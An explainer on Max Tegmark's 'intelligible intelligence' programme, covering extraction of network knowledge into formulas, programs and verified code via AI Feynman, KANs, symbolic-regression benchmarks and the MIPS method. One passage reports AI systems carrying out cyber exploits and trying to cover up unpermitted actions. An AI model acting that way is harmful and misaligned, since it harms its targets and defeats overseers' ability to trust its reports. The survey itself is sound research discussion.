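# Intelligible intelligence: extracting what neural networks learn into systems people can inspect

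## What intelligible intelligence proposes, and why it might make AI trustworthy

Intelligible intelligence is a research programme that aims to turn what neural networks learn into systems that people can inspect. Researchers first train a network to do a task well, though usually nobody can explain why it works. They then convert what it learned into an equation, a program or a set of rules (extraction), and use that instead of the network (replacement).

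The name comes from Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He spent 25 years on cosmology, moved his research group to machine learning around 2016, and leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks to humanity's survival. The speaker biography for his 2025 talk *How Symmetry & Geometry Help Neural Representations Generalize* still lists intelligible intelligence as the focus of his AI research, although the method has changed considerably since he first won funding for it.

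### What a neural network is, and why people call it a black box

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it. A list of numbers goes in (the pixels of a photograph, say, or codes that stand for words), the network multiplies and adds them in successive layers, and another list comes out. Each layer consists of simple units called neurons, after the cells in brains that loosely inspired them. A typical neuron computes

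$$\text{output} = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

where the $x$'s are the outputs of the layer before. The $w$'s are the weights: they set how strongly each neuron affects the next. Weights and offsets like $b$ together make up the network's parameters, which Tegmark likes to call knobs.

Training is the procedure that sets the knobs. It starts from random values. A computer feeds the network examples, sums up its errors in a single number, the loss $L$, and nudges every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

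$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

with $\eta$ a small step size. Then it does this again, often millions of times. At no point does anybody write in a rule for the task. In an image network the early layers may come to respond to edges and the later ones to faces, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, but those features emerge from the nudging and no programmer chose them.

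Two kinds of network matter most for extraction. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a running memory, its hidden state, from each step to the next. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) writes the hidden state as $h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i)$ and the output as $y_i = g(h_i)$. A person adding two long numbers on paper works similarly, with the carried digit as the memory. A transformer takes in a whole stretch of input at once and uses a mechanism called attention to weigh which parts are relevant to which others. Most leading AI systems are transformers, including the large language models that write text and code.

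Anyone who has a neural network's file can print out every weight, but the printout doesn't explain how the network works. This is true even for small networks. For example, a 2021 talk by Tegmark at the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI), a research centre he helped launch, included a slide about a network with 867,488 parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

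One source of the confusion is that a single weight need not mean anything on its own. Michaud and colleagues work through a simple case, a recurrent network whose update is $h_i = Wh_{i-1} + Vx_i + b$. For any invertible matrix $A$, we can replace $W$ by $AWA^{-1}$, $V$ by $AV$ and $b$ by $Ab$, then undo $A$ where the output is computed from the hidden state. This can change nearly every weight, yet the network gives exactly the same answers. Since training starts from random weights, it ends up at an arbitrary one of these equivalent versions, so the weights can look like noise even when the algorithm they carry out is simple. This kind of mess can be removed, at least in principle, but it is unclear how much of the mess in a large language model it accounts for.

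At the end of 2026, "black box" still seems a fair description of neural networks, because people can observe their behaviour but cannot yet account for it. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained networks, and two of the field's best-known teams have adopted less ambitious goals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes how the AI company Anthropic's team has moved away from a long-term effort to understand networks fully and towards work that could help safety within about 18 months. A year earlier, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported a similar change at Google DeepMind. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more optimistic. He argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters,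 and that the field misread early evidence as showing that networks were hopelessly tangled. Even if he is right, a person would need to understand how the whole model works, not just what most of its neurons do, to write a replacement.

### The two-stage plan from 2018 to 2026

The plan was in place by July 2018, when the Templeton World Charity Foundation's two-year *Intelligible Intelligence* grant to Tegmark began. The grant's main technical aim was an algorithm that would turn a neural network into the simplest possible traditional code, which humans could read or existing verification tools could analyse. The intended applications were software that recommends for or against probation, or that assigns people "risk scores", where a full understanding might expose hidden biases.

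Tegmark expects a network's abilities to survive such a translation because he attributes them to differentiability, not inscrutability. Some researchers had guessed that inscrutability is part of what makes networks powerful, an idea he called "total nonsense" on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Max Tegmark* episode of January 2021. He argued there, and in his IAIFI talk, that turning one of a network's knobs slightly changes the output slightly, so the computer can tell whether the turn helped. Changing a random letter in a Python program will most likely crash it, and the crash gives no hint of whether the change was a step in the right direction. With a network, every setting of the knobs is a working program, so training can move gradually from a bad one to a good one. On this account, networks are good for finding a solution, but there is no reason to keep the solution in that form once training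 has found it.

The argument removes one reason for pessimism, but it doesn't show that the search will end in a short program, because a smooth search can just as well arrive at a function with no compact description. Tegmark's positive evidence is an analogy with people. The young Galileo could presumably catch an apple because a network in his head had learned how apples fly, and he later wrote down the parabola. Rockets steer using ordinary code that embodies Newton's laws, with no neural network. But thrown apples obey a very short law. People also use the neurons in their heads to recognise faces, and nobody has managed to write down how they do it. Tegmark's first major example, a program called AI Feynman, used a trained network to help recover 100 known physics formulas from tables of numbers, so it too dealt only with cases where a short formula existed.

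The best-known statement of the plan comes from Max Tegmark's interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2022). Tegmark said that training a black box that does something smart should be only the first stage, and that the second should be to ask, "How do we get the knowledge out and put it in a safer system?" He described his approach as, more or less, interpretability on steroids, since the goal is a system that people completely understand before it has any power over human lives.

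He also said in that interview that AI had followed "the worst-case scenario". He had hoped that powerful AI would be difficult to build, leaving more time for safety research, and that it would arrive by a route that gave people insight into how it worked. Instead, he said, it arrived as "humongous black boxes" with some 200 billion knobs. They were easy enough to build that every company was building its own, and so profitable that he found it hard to imagine anyone pausing to make them safe.

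In the same conversation Tegmark mentioned a language model that could not multiply 11 by 13, yet three years later language models had become the instrument for his second stage. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk of about five minutes, Tegmark (2025) proposed not deploying the most powerful future networks at all. People would instead use them to discover new algorithms and knowledge, which the networks would then write out as software, together with a mathematical proof that the software does what it should. Tegmark calls this vericoding. He said that if the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thought up a new way to fly a rocket, nobody would put Bengio on board to steer. They would ask him to code it up and then verify the code. *Neural network interpretability* (Tegmark, 2026), a talk from 1 September 2026, describes the "ultimate interpretability challenge" in its abstract as getting AI systems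 to "self-export" their learned algorithms and knowledge into formally verified code.

Tegmark presents all this as one continuous programme. The goal has stayed the same, but the method has changed. Under the 2018 plan, an outside algorithm takes the network apart, and researchers can judge the result by its faithfulness, meaning how closely its outputs match the network's. With self-export, the model writes the code itself, and no one examines the network's internals. The code may not resemble the model's own computation, but for many purposes this doesn't matter as long as the code provably does its job. That proof requires someone to specify exactly what the code must do.

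### Readable by people, checkable by machines

The Templeton project aimed for code that humans can read or that verification tools can analyse. The word "intelligible" covers both, but code can easily have one property without the other.

A judge can follow every step of a risk score that adds up points for age and past convictions. No one could prove the score correct, though, because no one has stated exactly what a correct risk score would be. By contrast, a machine-written program of a hundred thousand lines may come with an even longer proof. No person will ever read either, but a computer can check the proof to confirm that the program meets a stated requirement.

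The stated requirement is the specification, a precise mathematical statement of what a program must do. For a program that sorts lists, it fits on one line:

> For every list *x*, sort(*x*) is in ascending order and is a rearrangement of *x*.

A proof is a chain of logical steps showing that the program satisfies this statement. It covers every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tried. A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step follows from the ones before. Producing and checking such proofs is called formal verification.

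The proposal relies on the fact that checking a proof is far easier than finding one, which Tegmark has stressed since at least 2021. He compares a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise, and says that a checker needs only 300 lines of Python, which is short enough for a person to read. If the checker is sound and the specification is right, it doesn't matter who wrote the program and the proof, or how clever or malicious the author was. This is why Tegmark says on the Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark* page that he will trust a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, only if he can prove it beneficial, because however smart it is, "it can't do the impossible".

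Real specifications are harder to read than the one for sorting. *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026), a set of slides by Tegmark and colleagues from his Beneficial AI Foundation, explains one for a function in a cryptography library. The function handles very large numbers in five 64-bit pieces and is written for speed, which makes its correctness hard to check by eye. The specification requires the output to equal the input modulo a number *p*, and both the whole output and each of its five pieces to stay within set bounds. According to the slides, humans currently write the specifications, AI coding agents can write the proofs, and the proof checker Lean checks them.

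If the specification in the sorting example left out the words "and is a rearrangement of *x*", a program that always returns an empty list would pass with a valid proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes this as one of the central difficulties of vericoding, in which code, specification and proof can each fail independently, and a program can satisfy a vacuous specification, one that requires nothing of interest.

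A system can also fully meet a specification that leaves out what people care about most. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Tegmark gave the example of the Germanwings pilot Andreas Lubitz, who told his airliner's autopilot to descend into the Alps. The autopilot obeyed, even though the aircraft had a map of the mountains on board. A proof that the autopilot always carries out altitude commands would have remained true during the descent. Tegmark treats giving machines the right goals as a separate problem, and neither extraction nor proof solves it.

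People may not read even readable code carefully enough. Tegmark argues that the real harm from automation so far has come from trust in systems that people understood less well than they thought. His examples include the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 Max and a trading program at the firm Knight Capital that, by his account, lost $10 million a minute for 44 minutes. Both are good examples of misplaced trust, but they are awkward for the programme because neither system was a neural network. Both were conventional code, which is what the programme would translate networks into. Making code readable doesn't ensure that anyone has understood it, and this is arguably the best reason for wanting machine-checked proof as well.

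### The argument for trust

Tegmark usually makes the case by way of rockets and apples. Stated as an argument, it needs four claims to hold at once.

1. Neural networks find valuable knowledge, including knowledge that people don't already have. AI Feynman cannot settle this, since its formulas came out of a textbook. Networks trained on real scientific data offer a better test, as do experiments on whether networks learn general rules or collections of shortcuts that happen to work on familiar examples.
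2. People or machines can separate that knowledge from the network. Michaud and colleagues provided an early test when they turned small recurrent networks into Python programs automatically, with success on 32 of 62 tasks. Tougher tests come from large language models, from self-export, and from measurements of how much accuracy a readable replacement gives up.
3. People can inspect the separated form, or machines can prove things about it. Studies of people trying to learn what a network knows bear on the human half of this. For the machine half, *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports success rates between 27% and 82%, depending on the programming language. Theorems about what no extraction method and no proof can achieve bear on both.
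4. Only the separated form goes into use. No laboratory experiment can test this one, because it is a claim about what companies, governments and customers will choose to do.

The argument needs all of its claims to hold, and there is some tension between them. The most valuable knowledge is the kind that people have failed to find for themselves, and they may have missed some of it because it can't be stated briefly. Tegmark grants that people can code up only "a modest fraction" of what is in their own brains, but he conjectures that the extractable share grows with intelligence.

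The claim that only extracted knowledge goes into use is false today. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and they were using the networks themselves. It is not obvious what would change this. Chatbot users want everything the network can do, and no one knows how to write all of that as a program, let alone as a specification. Commercial pressure, which Tegmark himself identified in 2022, also favors using the networks directly.

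A weaker version of the claim is much easier to defend. On the podcast in 2021, Tegmark suggested that a car's driving computer should be physically separate from its entertainment system and run on verified software, while the music player could remain poorly understood. He said companies should identify the few systems whose failure would threaten everything and hold those to the highest standard. If the other three claims hold for such systems, the programme can produce trustworthy components, such as a guidance program or a cryptography library, even while most other systems remain black boxes. That would be valuable, but it is much less than the trustworthy superintelligence of Tegmark's statement for the Future of Life Institute, or the proof-based guarantees that he and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro called for in their 2023 paper "Provably safe systems".

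Even full replacement would require someone to train and run the powerful network to extract its knowledge, and under self-export that network is an active system that writes code. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. A verified program is safe to the extent of its specification, whatever produced it, but the proof doesn't protect against anything else the network does while producing it. The first stage therefore needs safeguards that the two-stage plan doesn't supply.

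### Competing answers to the black box

Other researchers start from the same problem but propose different solutions. Some would build readable models from the start and never train a black box. *Foundations of Interpretability*, IPAM's overview of a 2026 mathematics workshop in Los Angeles, traces this line of work to the 2000s. Others would keep the network in use and study its internals to catch and explain bad behaviour. Still others would use the network only to learn from. It would never go into service, and people would act on what they had understood from studying it.

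## Recovering equations whose answers are already known

The simplest way to test an extraction method is to generate a table of numbers from a known formula and check whether the method recovers the formula. Tegmark's group started with this kind of test, using the program AI Feynman. The program performs symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data and is as simple as possible. Each row of the table lists the values of variables $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a result $y$, and the task is to find the function $f$ for which $y = f(x_1, \dots, x_n)$.

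People were finding equations in data long before computers. Udrescu and Tegmark (2019), in *AI Feynman*, give the example of Johannes Kepler, who got access to the world's best planetary tables in 1601 and needed four years and about 40 failed attempts to discover that Mars moves in an ellipse. Kepler had to find the form of the equation, which is much harder than ordinary statistical regression, where a person picks the form (a straight line, say) and the computer only fills in the coefficients.

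### Why the search is hard

A computer can treat a formula as a string of symbols. In reverse Polish notation, where each operator comes after the things it acts on, the relativistic momentum $mv/\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$ becomes the 14-symbol string `mv*1vv*cc*/-R/`, with R for square root. An alphabet of $s$ symbols gives $s^n$ strings of length $n$, so an alphabet of 15 gives about 170 million strings of length 7 and about $3 \times 10^{16}$ of length 14. At a million strings per second, checking the first set takes about three minutes and checking the second takes more than 900 years. A program can skip most of the strings because they are meaningless, but the number of meaningful ones also grows exponentially with length.

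Genetic programming is the most common way around this. The computer maintains a population of formulas, changes them at random, splices pieces of one into another, and keeps those that fit the data best. Eureqa, a commercial program, and PySR, a free one, both work this way. Udrescu and Tegmark point out that if the true formula is a ratio, its numerator may fit the data badly on its own, so the search may discard it. The search can also get stuck on a fairly accurate formula of the wrong form, since every small change makes it worse.

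Accuracy can't be the only goal, either, because a long enough formula will fit any finite table, including the noise in it. Most programs therefore weigh error against complexity. Many return the Pareto frontier, which is the set of formulas for which no other candidate is both simpler and more accurate. Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020) illustrate it in *AI Feynman 2.0* with data on how kinetic energy depends on mass, velocity and the speed of light. Their program found four formulas on the frontier. Two of them, the schoolbook $mv^2/2$ and Einstein's formula, stood out because a little extra complexity made them much more accurate. The program measures complexity in bits, and $mv^2/2$ has a complexity of about 13.6 bits (six symbols from an alphabet of four, at two bits each, plus 1.6 bits for the number 2). Which formula is better depends on how fast things are moving and how much error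 the user can accept.

### How AI Feynman takes a problem apart

AI Feynman relies on properties that distinguish formulas in physics from typical functions. The formulas have units, they often have symmetries, and they often split into parts with no variables in common. The program tries to exploit each of these properties, starting with those that take little computation.

The program begins with dimensional analysis, which uses the rule that both sides of an equation must have the same units. Momentum has units of mass times speed, so the relativistic formula must be $mv$ multiplied by some function of the ratio $a = v/c$. This cuts three variables to one. The remaining function, $1/\sqrt{1-a^2}$, is short enough to find by brute-force search, and the program solved the problem in 13 seconds.

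The program next tries to fit a polynomial of degree four or lower, which only requires solving linear equations. If that fails, it searches by brute force through all valid strings in order of length, using three alphabets in turn. The program also repeats both steps on transformed versions of $y$, such as its square, logarithm or inverse. For example, the formula for the distance between two points contains a square root, but the squared distance is a polynomial.

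Only when all this has failed does the program train a neural network on the table. It needs the network because the tests for symmetry require values of $f$ at points that are not in the table, and the network can supply good estimates of them. To test two variables for symmetry, the program adds the same amount to both. If the network's output stays the same, only the difference between the variables matters, and one new variable can replace the two. Similar tests cover sums, products and ratios. To test whether a function of two variables $u$ and $v$ is a product of two separate parts, the program picks a fixed value for each, $u_0$ and $v_0$, and checks whether

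$$f(u,v) = \frac{f(u,v_0)\,f(u_0,v)}{f(u_0,v_0)}$$

holds across the data, to within ten times the network's own error. If it does, each part becomes a smaller problem, and the whole procedure starts again on each one.

Newton's law of gravitation shows how this works with nine variables:

$$F = \frac{Gm_1m_2}{\Delta x^2+\Delta y^2+\Delta z^2}$$

Here $\Delta x = x_2-x_1$ is the distance between the two masses along one axis, and $\Delta y$ and $\Delta z$ are the distances along the other two.

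| Step | What the program does | Variables left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Takes in $G$, two masses and six coordinates | 9 |
| Dimensional analysis | Divides $F$ by $Gm_1^2/x_1^2$ and forms the ratios $a=m_2/m_1$, $b=x_2/x_1$, $c=y_2/x_1$, $d=y_1/x_1$, $e=z_2/x_1$, $f=z_1/x_1$ | 6 |
| First symmetry | Finds that $c$ and $d$ matter only through $g=c-d$ | 5 |
| Second symmetry | Finds that $e$ and $f$ matter only through $h=e-f$ | 4 |
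| Separability | Splits the function into a part with $a$ and a part with $b$, $g$ and $h$ | 1 and 3 |

The remaining expression is $a$ multiplied by $1/[(b-1)^2+g^2+h^2]$. The first factor is already a polynomial, and the second becomes one when the program inverts it. The full solution took about 100 minutes and a million data points, while ten points were enough for most of the formulas that didn't need a network.

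### How well it did

Udrescu and Tegmark took 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, an introductory course, and generated a table of data for each. With two hours of processor time per equation, AI Feynman solved all 100 and Eureqa solved 71. (Eureqa's total is given as 68 in the paper's conclusion.) On 20 harder equations from more advanced textbooks, AI Feynman solved 90% and Eureqa 15%.

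The second result is more convincing because Udrescu and Tegmark chose the 20 harder equations only after fixing all of their program's settings. They had tuned the program on the first 100 equations, which they say should count as a training set. Many of those 100 are also very easy. For example, dimensional analysis alone gives $E = \hbar\omega$.

It is less clear how much the neural network contributed. Going by the paper's list of the methods behind each solution, the network helped with only seven of the 100 equations, and with seven of the 18 harder ones that the program solved. Dimensional analysis, polynomial fitting and brute force solved the rest. However, when Udrescu and Tegmark switched off dimensional analysis, the program still solved 93 of the 100 and relied heavily on the network. It used the network six times on the gravitation equation alone: three times to find the coordinate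 differences, twice to group $G$ with the masses, and once to split off that group. So the network can find this kind of structure, but on most of these problems, methods that needed less computation could find it too.

One of the two failures on the harder set was a formula for the power of gravitational waves. It should have split into two parts, but a fifth power in the denominator made its values vary so widely that the network's estimates failed the separability test. Brute force would then have needed about two years. The other formula, from a textbook on electrodynamics, would have taken brute force 100 times the age of the universe, mostly because the alphabet had no symbol for squaring and no short way to write $4\pi$. With a squaring symbol and different units, the same search would have been quick, because a formula's length depends on the symbols and units that AI Feynman's users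 choose.

### What AI Feynman 2.0 added

The first version checked for only a few kinds of structure, namely sums, differences, products and ratios. The second version looks for more general kinds of structure in the network's gradient, the list of slopes that describe how the output changes with each input.

Suppose $x$ and $y$ affect $f$ only through some unknown combination $h(x,y)$, so that $f(x,y,z) = g[h(x,y),z]$. By the chain rule,

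$$\frac{\partial f/\partial x}{\partial f/\partial y} = \frac{\partial h/\partial x}{\partial h/\partial y}$$

and the right-hand side doesn't contain $z$. The program can therefore vary $z$ and check whether the ratio of the two slopes stays the same. If it does, $h$ exists, and the program knows this before it has any idea what $h$ is. Only then does it start the expensive search for $h$. Udrescu and colleagues call this kind of structure modularity. Their program tests for six types of it.

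The other main change was in which formulas the program keeps. Version one accepted a formula if its error fell below a threshold, which works badly with noisy data because even the correct formula then has some error. Version two keeps a Pareto frontier at every stage and measures errors on a logarithmic scale, so that a few outliers can't skew the result. It also drops a candidate after a handful of data points if a statistical test shows it has almost no chance of beating the current best.

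This made the method much more tolerant of noise. When Udrescu and colleagues added random noise to the 100 Feynman problems, the new version still recovered 73 of the formulas at the highest level they tried, 0.1. The old version recovered none at that level, and for most formulas it tolerated only a tenth or a hundredth as much noise as the new one. On twelve new problems, chosen before any were tested, the old version solved five and the new version solved all twelve.

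In both versions, the program probes its network for structure, uses what it finds to build smaller tables, and then discards the network without translating it into a formula. This is still a form of extraction, because knowledge the network gained in training ends up in the final formula, but it doesn't come close to explaining what the network computes. It also works only when the network has a few inputs that already mean something.

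### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

In 2024 Ziming Liu, Tegmark and colleagues proposed a network that people could turn into a formula more directly, the Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN). An ordinary network has an adjustable number on each connection and the same fixed curve in every neuron. In a KAN, as *A Benchmarking Study of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Tabular Data* (2024) explains, each connection carries its own learnable curve, and the neurons only add. The name comes from a theorem that *KAGNNs* (2024) gives as

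$$f(x_1,\dots,x_d) = \sum_{i=1}^{2d+1} \Phi_i\!\left(\sum_{j=1}^{d} \phi_{ij}(x_j)\right)$$

for continuous functions of $d$ variables between 0 and 1. Every $\Phi_i$ and $\phi_{ij}$ is a function of a single variable, so addition is the only operation that brings variables together. The theorem allows these functions to be extremely complicated. KANs use simpler ones and make up for it by stacking more layers.

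Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) are attractive because they learn functions of one variable, which anyone can plot. Liu and colleagues' introductory example was $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$. After training and pruning, the KAN had three curves left, which looked like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. Replacing each curve with the function it resembled and refitting the constants recovered the formula.

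Within months, Yu and colleagues compared KANs with ordinary networks matched on parameters or computation in *KAN or MLP: A Fairer Comparison* (2024). The ordinary networks did better at vision, language, audio and standard machine-learning tasks. KANs did better only at fitting symbolic formulas, and that advantage seemed to come from their flexible curves, since ordinary networks given the same type of curve did as well or better. *KAA* (2025) builds on KANs and praises their success in symbolic regression, but acknowledges that good performance can be hard to achieve in practice.

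This criticism is about accuracy, and a small KAN is still easier to read than a small ordinary network. But three curves are readable mainly because there are so few. A KAN with a hundred thousand curves would be another black box, and the introductory example gives no reason to expect that training will usually leave only a few.

### Independent tests

Researchers who write both the program and the test have many chances to make the program look better than it is, usually without meaning to. The main shared benchmark in symbolic regression is SRBench, which La Cava and colleagues launched in 2021. According to *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025), it compared 14 methods across hundreds of datasets. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) counts 130 problems with a known formula and 122 without. In *Call for Action* (2025), Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues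 updated the benchmark and nearly doubled the number of methods.

The more recent *SymbolicArena* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 methods on 50 problems distilled from a pool of 664, and scored how well each method fit the data separately from how well it found the formula. The method with the most accurate predictions, iMCTS, scored 78 out of 100 for accuracy but only 42 for matching the true formula. The best score for matching was 48, by FePySR. Since a correct formula earns full marks and an incorrect one can still earn up to half, no method can have recovered more than 48% of the formulas, and the highest recovery rate is probably a good deal lower.

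*From Score to Diagnosis* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers a plausible explanation. Most programs use a single number, the overall error, to guide their search, and two formulas can have similar errors for different reasons. The overall error shows that a candidate is wrong, but not where or what to change.

Language models complicate the testing further, because their training data almost certainly includes the Feynman equations. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's error on the Feynman problems dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, which looks more like recall than search. To get around this, they built 239 problems. For the 111 in LSR-Transform, they solved a Feynman equation for a different variable, so that the answer has an unfamiliar form. For the 128 in LSR-Synth, they combined standard terms from a science with invented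 ones. A reaction-rate problem, for example, might combine the familiar $-kA$ with the invented $kA^2/(1+\beta A^4)$.

When the benchmark launched, the best method found the right form, ignoring the values of constants, for 31.5% of the LSR-Transform problems. The paper also reports 28.1% for LSR-Synth, but that score covers only the 25 materials-science problems. In physics, no method reached 10%.

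Later systems have done much better on some measures. In the system that Xia, Sun and Liu (2025), in *SR-Scientist*, built, a language model works as an agent that writes code to analyse the data, proposes an equation, tests it and tries again. Ling, Cun and Chen (2026), in *InsightSR*, have a language model suggest promising pieces of formulas to PySR, which then does the searching. Their results are among the highest published in 2025 and 2026:

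| Problems | What counts as success | Score | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feynman equations | Exact formula | 95% | Ling and colleagues |
| LSR-Transform | Every prediction within 10% | 80.2% | Ling and colleagues |
| LSR-Synth | Predictions within 1%, ignoring the worst 5% | 63.6% | Xia and colleagues |
| LSR-Synth | Same formula as the true one | 7.75% | Xia and colleagues |

The 95% is the least impressive number here because the language model had probably seen the equations. The 80.2% may have a similar problem. Xia and colleagues left LSR-Transform out of their evaluation because their system reached a very small error on nearly half of the benchmark's problems after one round, which made them suspect memorization. That leaves LSR-Synth, where the best systems predict well but rarely find the formula. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) likewise reports that every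 method it compares finds the correct formula for less than 10% of LLM-SRBench problems.

These systems used models well behind the best of late 2026. Xia and colleagues got their highest accuracy with GPT-OSS-120B, and Ling and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. With stronger models, the approach would probably score higher than 7.75%.

For replacement, it may not matter much if a formula is wrong but predicts well. People can still read and check a short formula that stays within 1% of the truth, and Udrescu and colleagues note that physicists generally regard all known laws as approximations. The danger is in using the formula outside the range of the data, where two formulas that agreed closely can diverge. Shojaee and colleagues found that methods with more correct formulas also predicted better on data from outside the training range, though Xia and colleagues'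 system did fairly well on such data despite finding few exact formulas. A wrong formula can therefore still be useful, but people can easily trust it too far because it looks like a law of nature, which Udrescu and colleagues list among the risks of their own work.

### What a known answer leaves untested

In nearly all these tests, someone generated the data from a short formula, so the program always had one to find. Udrescu and Tegmark's own results suggest how much this helps. When they tried AI Feynman on a set of rather arbitrary formulas from another paper, its success rate fell to 66.7%, compared with 48.9% for Eureqa. They attribute the drop to the lack of symmetry and separability in formulas that don't come from physics. Even those formulas were short, whereas the computation a network uses to recognise a face may not reduce to a short formula.

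The tests also supply the right variables. AI Feynman received masses and coordinates, with their units, and could limit its search to them. Real data rarely comes like this, and choosing what to measure can be most of the discovery. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) applied the program to the Moon's motion and concluded that such methods still depend on experts to prepare the data, especially to choose the coordinate system. The methods also have difficulty distinguishing fundamental effects from noise and small disturbances.

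Noise remains a problem for the newer systems too. With clean data, Ling and colleagues' system got every prediction within 10% on 97% of the Feynman problems. That share fell to 79% at a noise level of 0.001 and to 37% at 0.05. Specialised scientific data can be even harder. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* cites a 2025 study that tested 12 methods on 28 cosmology datasets and found that most did poorly.

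Knowing the equation in advance also lets researchers check whether the search has succeeded. Otherwise, they have to use their own judgement to choose a formula from a Pareto frontier, as researchers have since done with networks trained on astronomical data. On SRBench's 122 problems without a known formula, researchers can measure how well and how simply a method fits the data, but not whether it found the right law.

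Finally, these benchmarks compare the formula with the data, and most of the methods they test don't start from a trained network. High scores would show that computers can find short laws in tables of numbers, but they would be little evidence of faithfulness, because a formula can match the data perfectly while a network trained on the same data behaves differently, especially on unusual inputs. To test faithfulness, researchers have to start with the network and compare its outputs with those of the extracted program, as Michaud and colleagues did when they reused AI Feynman's solver to turn small recurrent networks into Python.

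## Turning small trained networks into readable programs

In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav showed how to extract a finite automaton from a recurrent network trained to recognise certain strings. A finite automaton is a list of states, with a table giving the next state for each state and input symbol. Their method ran the network on particular strings, built an automaton that gave the same outputs, and then searched for strings on which the two differed. In 2021 the same researchers introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues introduced Tracr, a compiler that turns a RASP program into a transformer's weights. Researchers can test interpretation methods on these transformers because they already know the program each one runs. But because these transformers are compiled rather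 than trained, a method that can read them may still fail on trained networks.

### From a recurrent network to Python

Michaud and colleagues built MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), a system that turns examples of a task into a Python function without requiring a person to interpret anything. It works on recurrent networks in which one small ordinary network, $f$, updates the hidden state and another, $g$, computes the output.

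Small networks are easier to take apart, so MIPS first looks for the smallest one that can do the task. Five numbers set the size: the length of the hidden state, and the width and depth of $f$ and of $g$. That allows about 75 million combinations, which MIPS puts in order of simplicity. At each size it tries, it trains five networks from different random starts, and it moves up the list until one of them gets every example in a test batch right. It then searches back down for the smallest size that works. In the resulting networks, the hidden state was a single number for 16 of the 62 benchmark tasks, and the longest had 81 numbers. The sizes often match what the task requires. For example, to output the number from $k$ steps back, a network has to store that number and all the later ones, which makes $k+1$ numbers, and the search found a hidden state of that length.

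The weights of these networks still look random, but MIPS is free to pick any of the equivalent versions of a network, so it looks for one with simple weights. It applies five "normalizers", always in the same order. Here $W$ is the matrix that updates the hidden state and $V$ is the one that brings in the input:

| Normalizer | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Whitening | Rescales the hidden state so that it varies equally in all directions, which makes the next step more stable |
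| Jordan normal form | Makes $W$ as close to diagonal as possible, so that the hidden variables affect each other as little as possible |
| Toeplitz | Uses the freedom that remains to simplify $V$ |
| De-bias | Moves constants out of the update and into the output wherever they have no lasting effect |
| Quantization | Rounds every weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number |

Normalizers can make a program much easier to read. For the task of adding up the last five numbers, the program that MIPS produced without them worked but wasn't readable in any useful sense. Its five variables all depended on each other, with updates such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With the normalizers, the program did the same job readably. It stored the newest number in `a`, moved the old `a` into `b`, the old `b` into `c` and so on, and returned `a+b+c+d+e`.

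The next step is to replace the decimal numbers in the hidden state with bits or whole numbers. If the inputs are bits or integers, the network only has to distinguish a limited number of situations, and its hidden states tend to bunch up accordingly. On binary addition, 10,000 hidden states formed four tight clusters, which MIPS interprets as the four possible values of two bits. It doesn't know which cluster stands for which pair of bits, so it tries all $4! = 24$ assignments and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. (This won't scale far. Three bits already need $8! = 40{,}320$ assignments, and four bits need about 21 trillion.)

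Integers show up as evenly spaced points, with some missing because the training data never produced them. Suppose a single hidden variable takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between pairs are 1.5, 3.0, 4.5 and 6.0, and the largest number that divides all of them is 1.5. Subtracting an offset of 0.2 and dividing by 1.5 gives the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. With several hidden variables, the points form a slanted grid, $h_i = Ak_i + b$, where $k_i$ is a list of integers. MIPS finds this grid in a similar way, using the areas or volumes of cells instead of gaps. The points from a trained network never lie exactly on the grid, so MIPS tries a range of tolerances and keeps the grid that gives the most compact description of the data.

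Now the functions $f$ and $g$ are just lookup tables, and the last step is to find a short formula for each. For bits, MIPS can always write out every row of the table that gives a 1 and join the rows with "or". If only the number of ones matters, it also tries a formula based on their sum, and it keeps whichever is shorter. For integers, it tries a linear function first and then falls back on AI Feynman's brute-force solver, with formulas of up to six symbols. It puts the formulas into a ready-made loop. This is the result for binary addition, with comments added:

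```python
def f(s, t):
    a = 0; b = 0              # output bit and carry
    ys = []
    for i in range(10):       # one pass per binary digit
        c = s[i]; d = t[i]    # current digit of each number
        next_a = b ^ c ^ d    # 1 if an odd number of them are 1
        next_b = b+c+d > 1    # 1 if at least two of them are 1
        a = next_a; b = next_b
        y = a                 # write down the output bit
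        ys.append(y)
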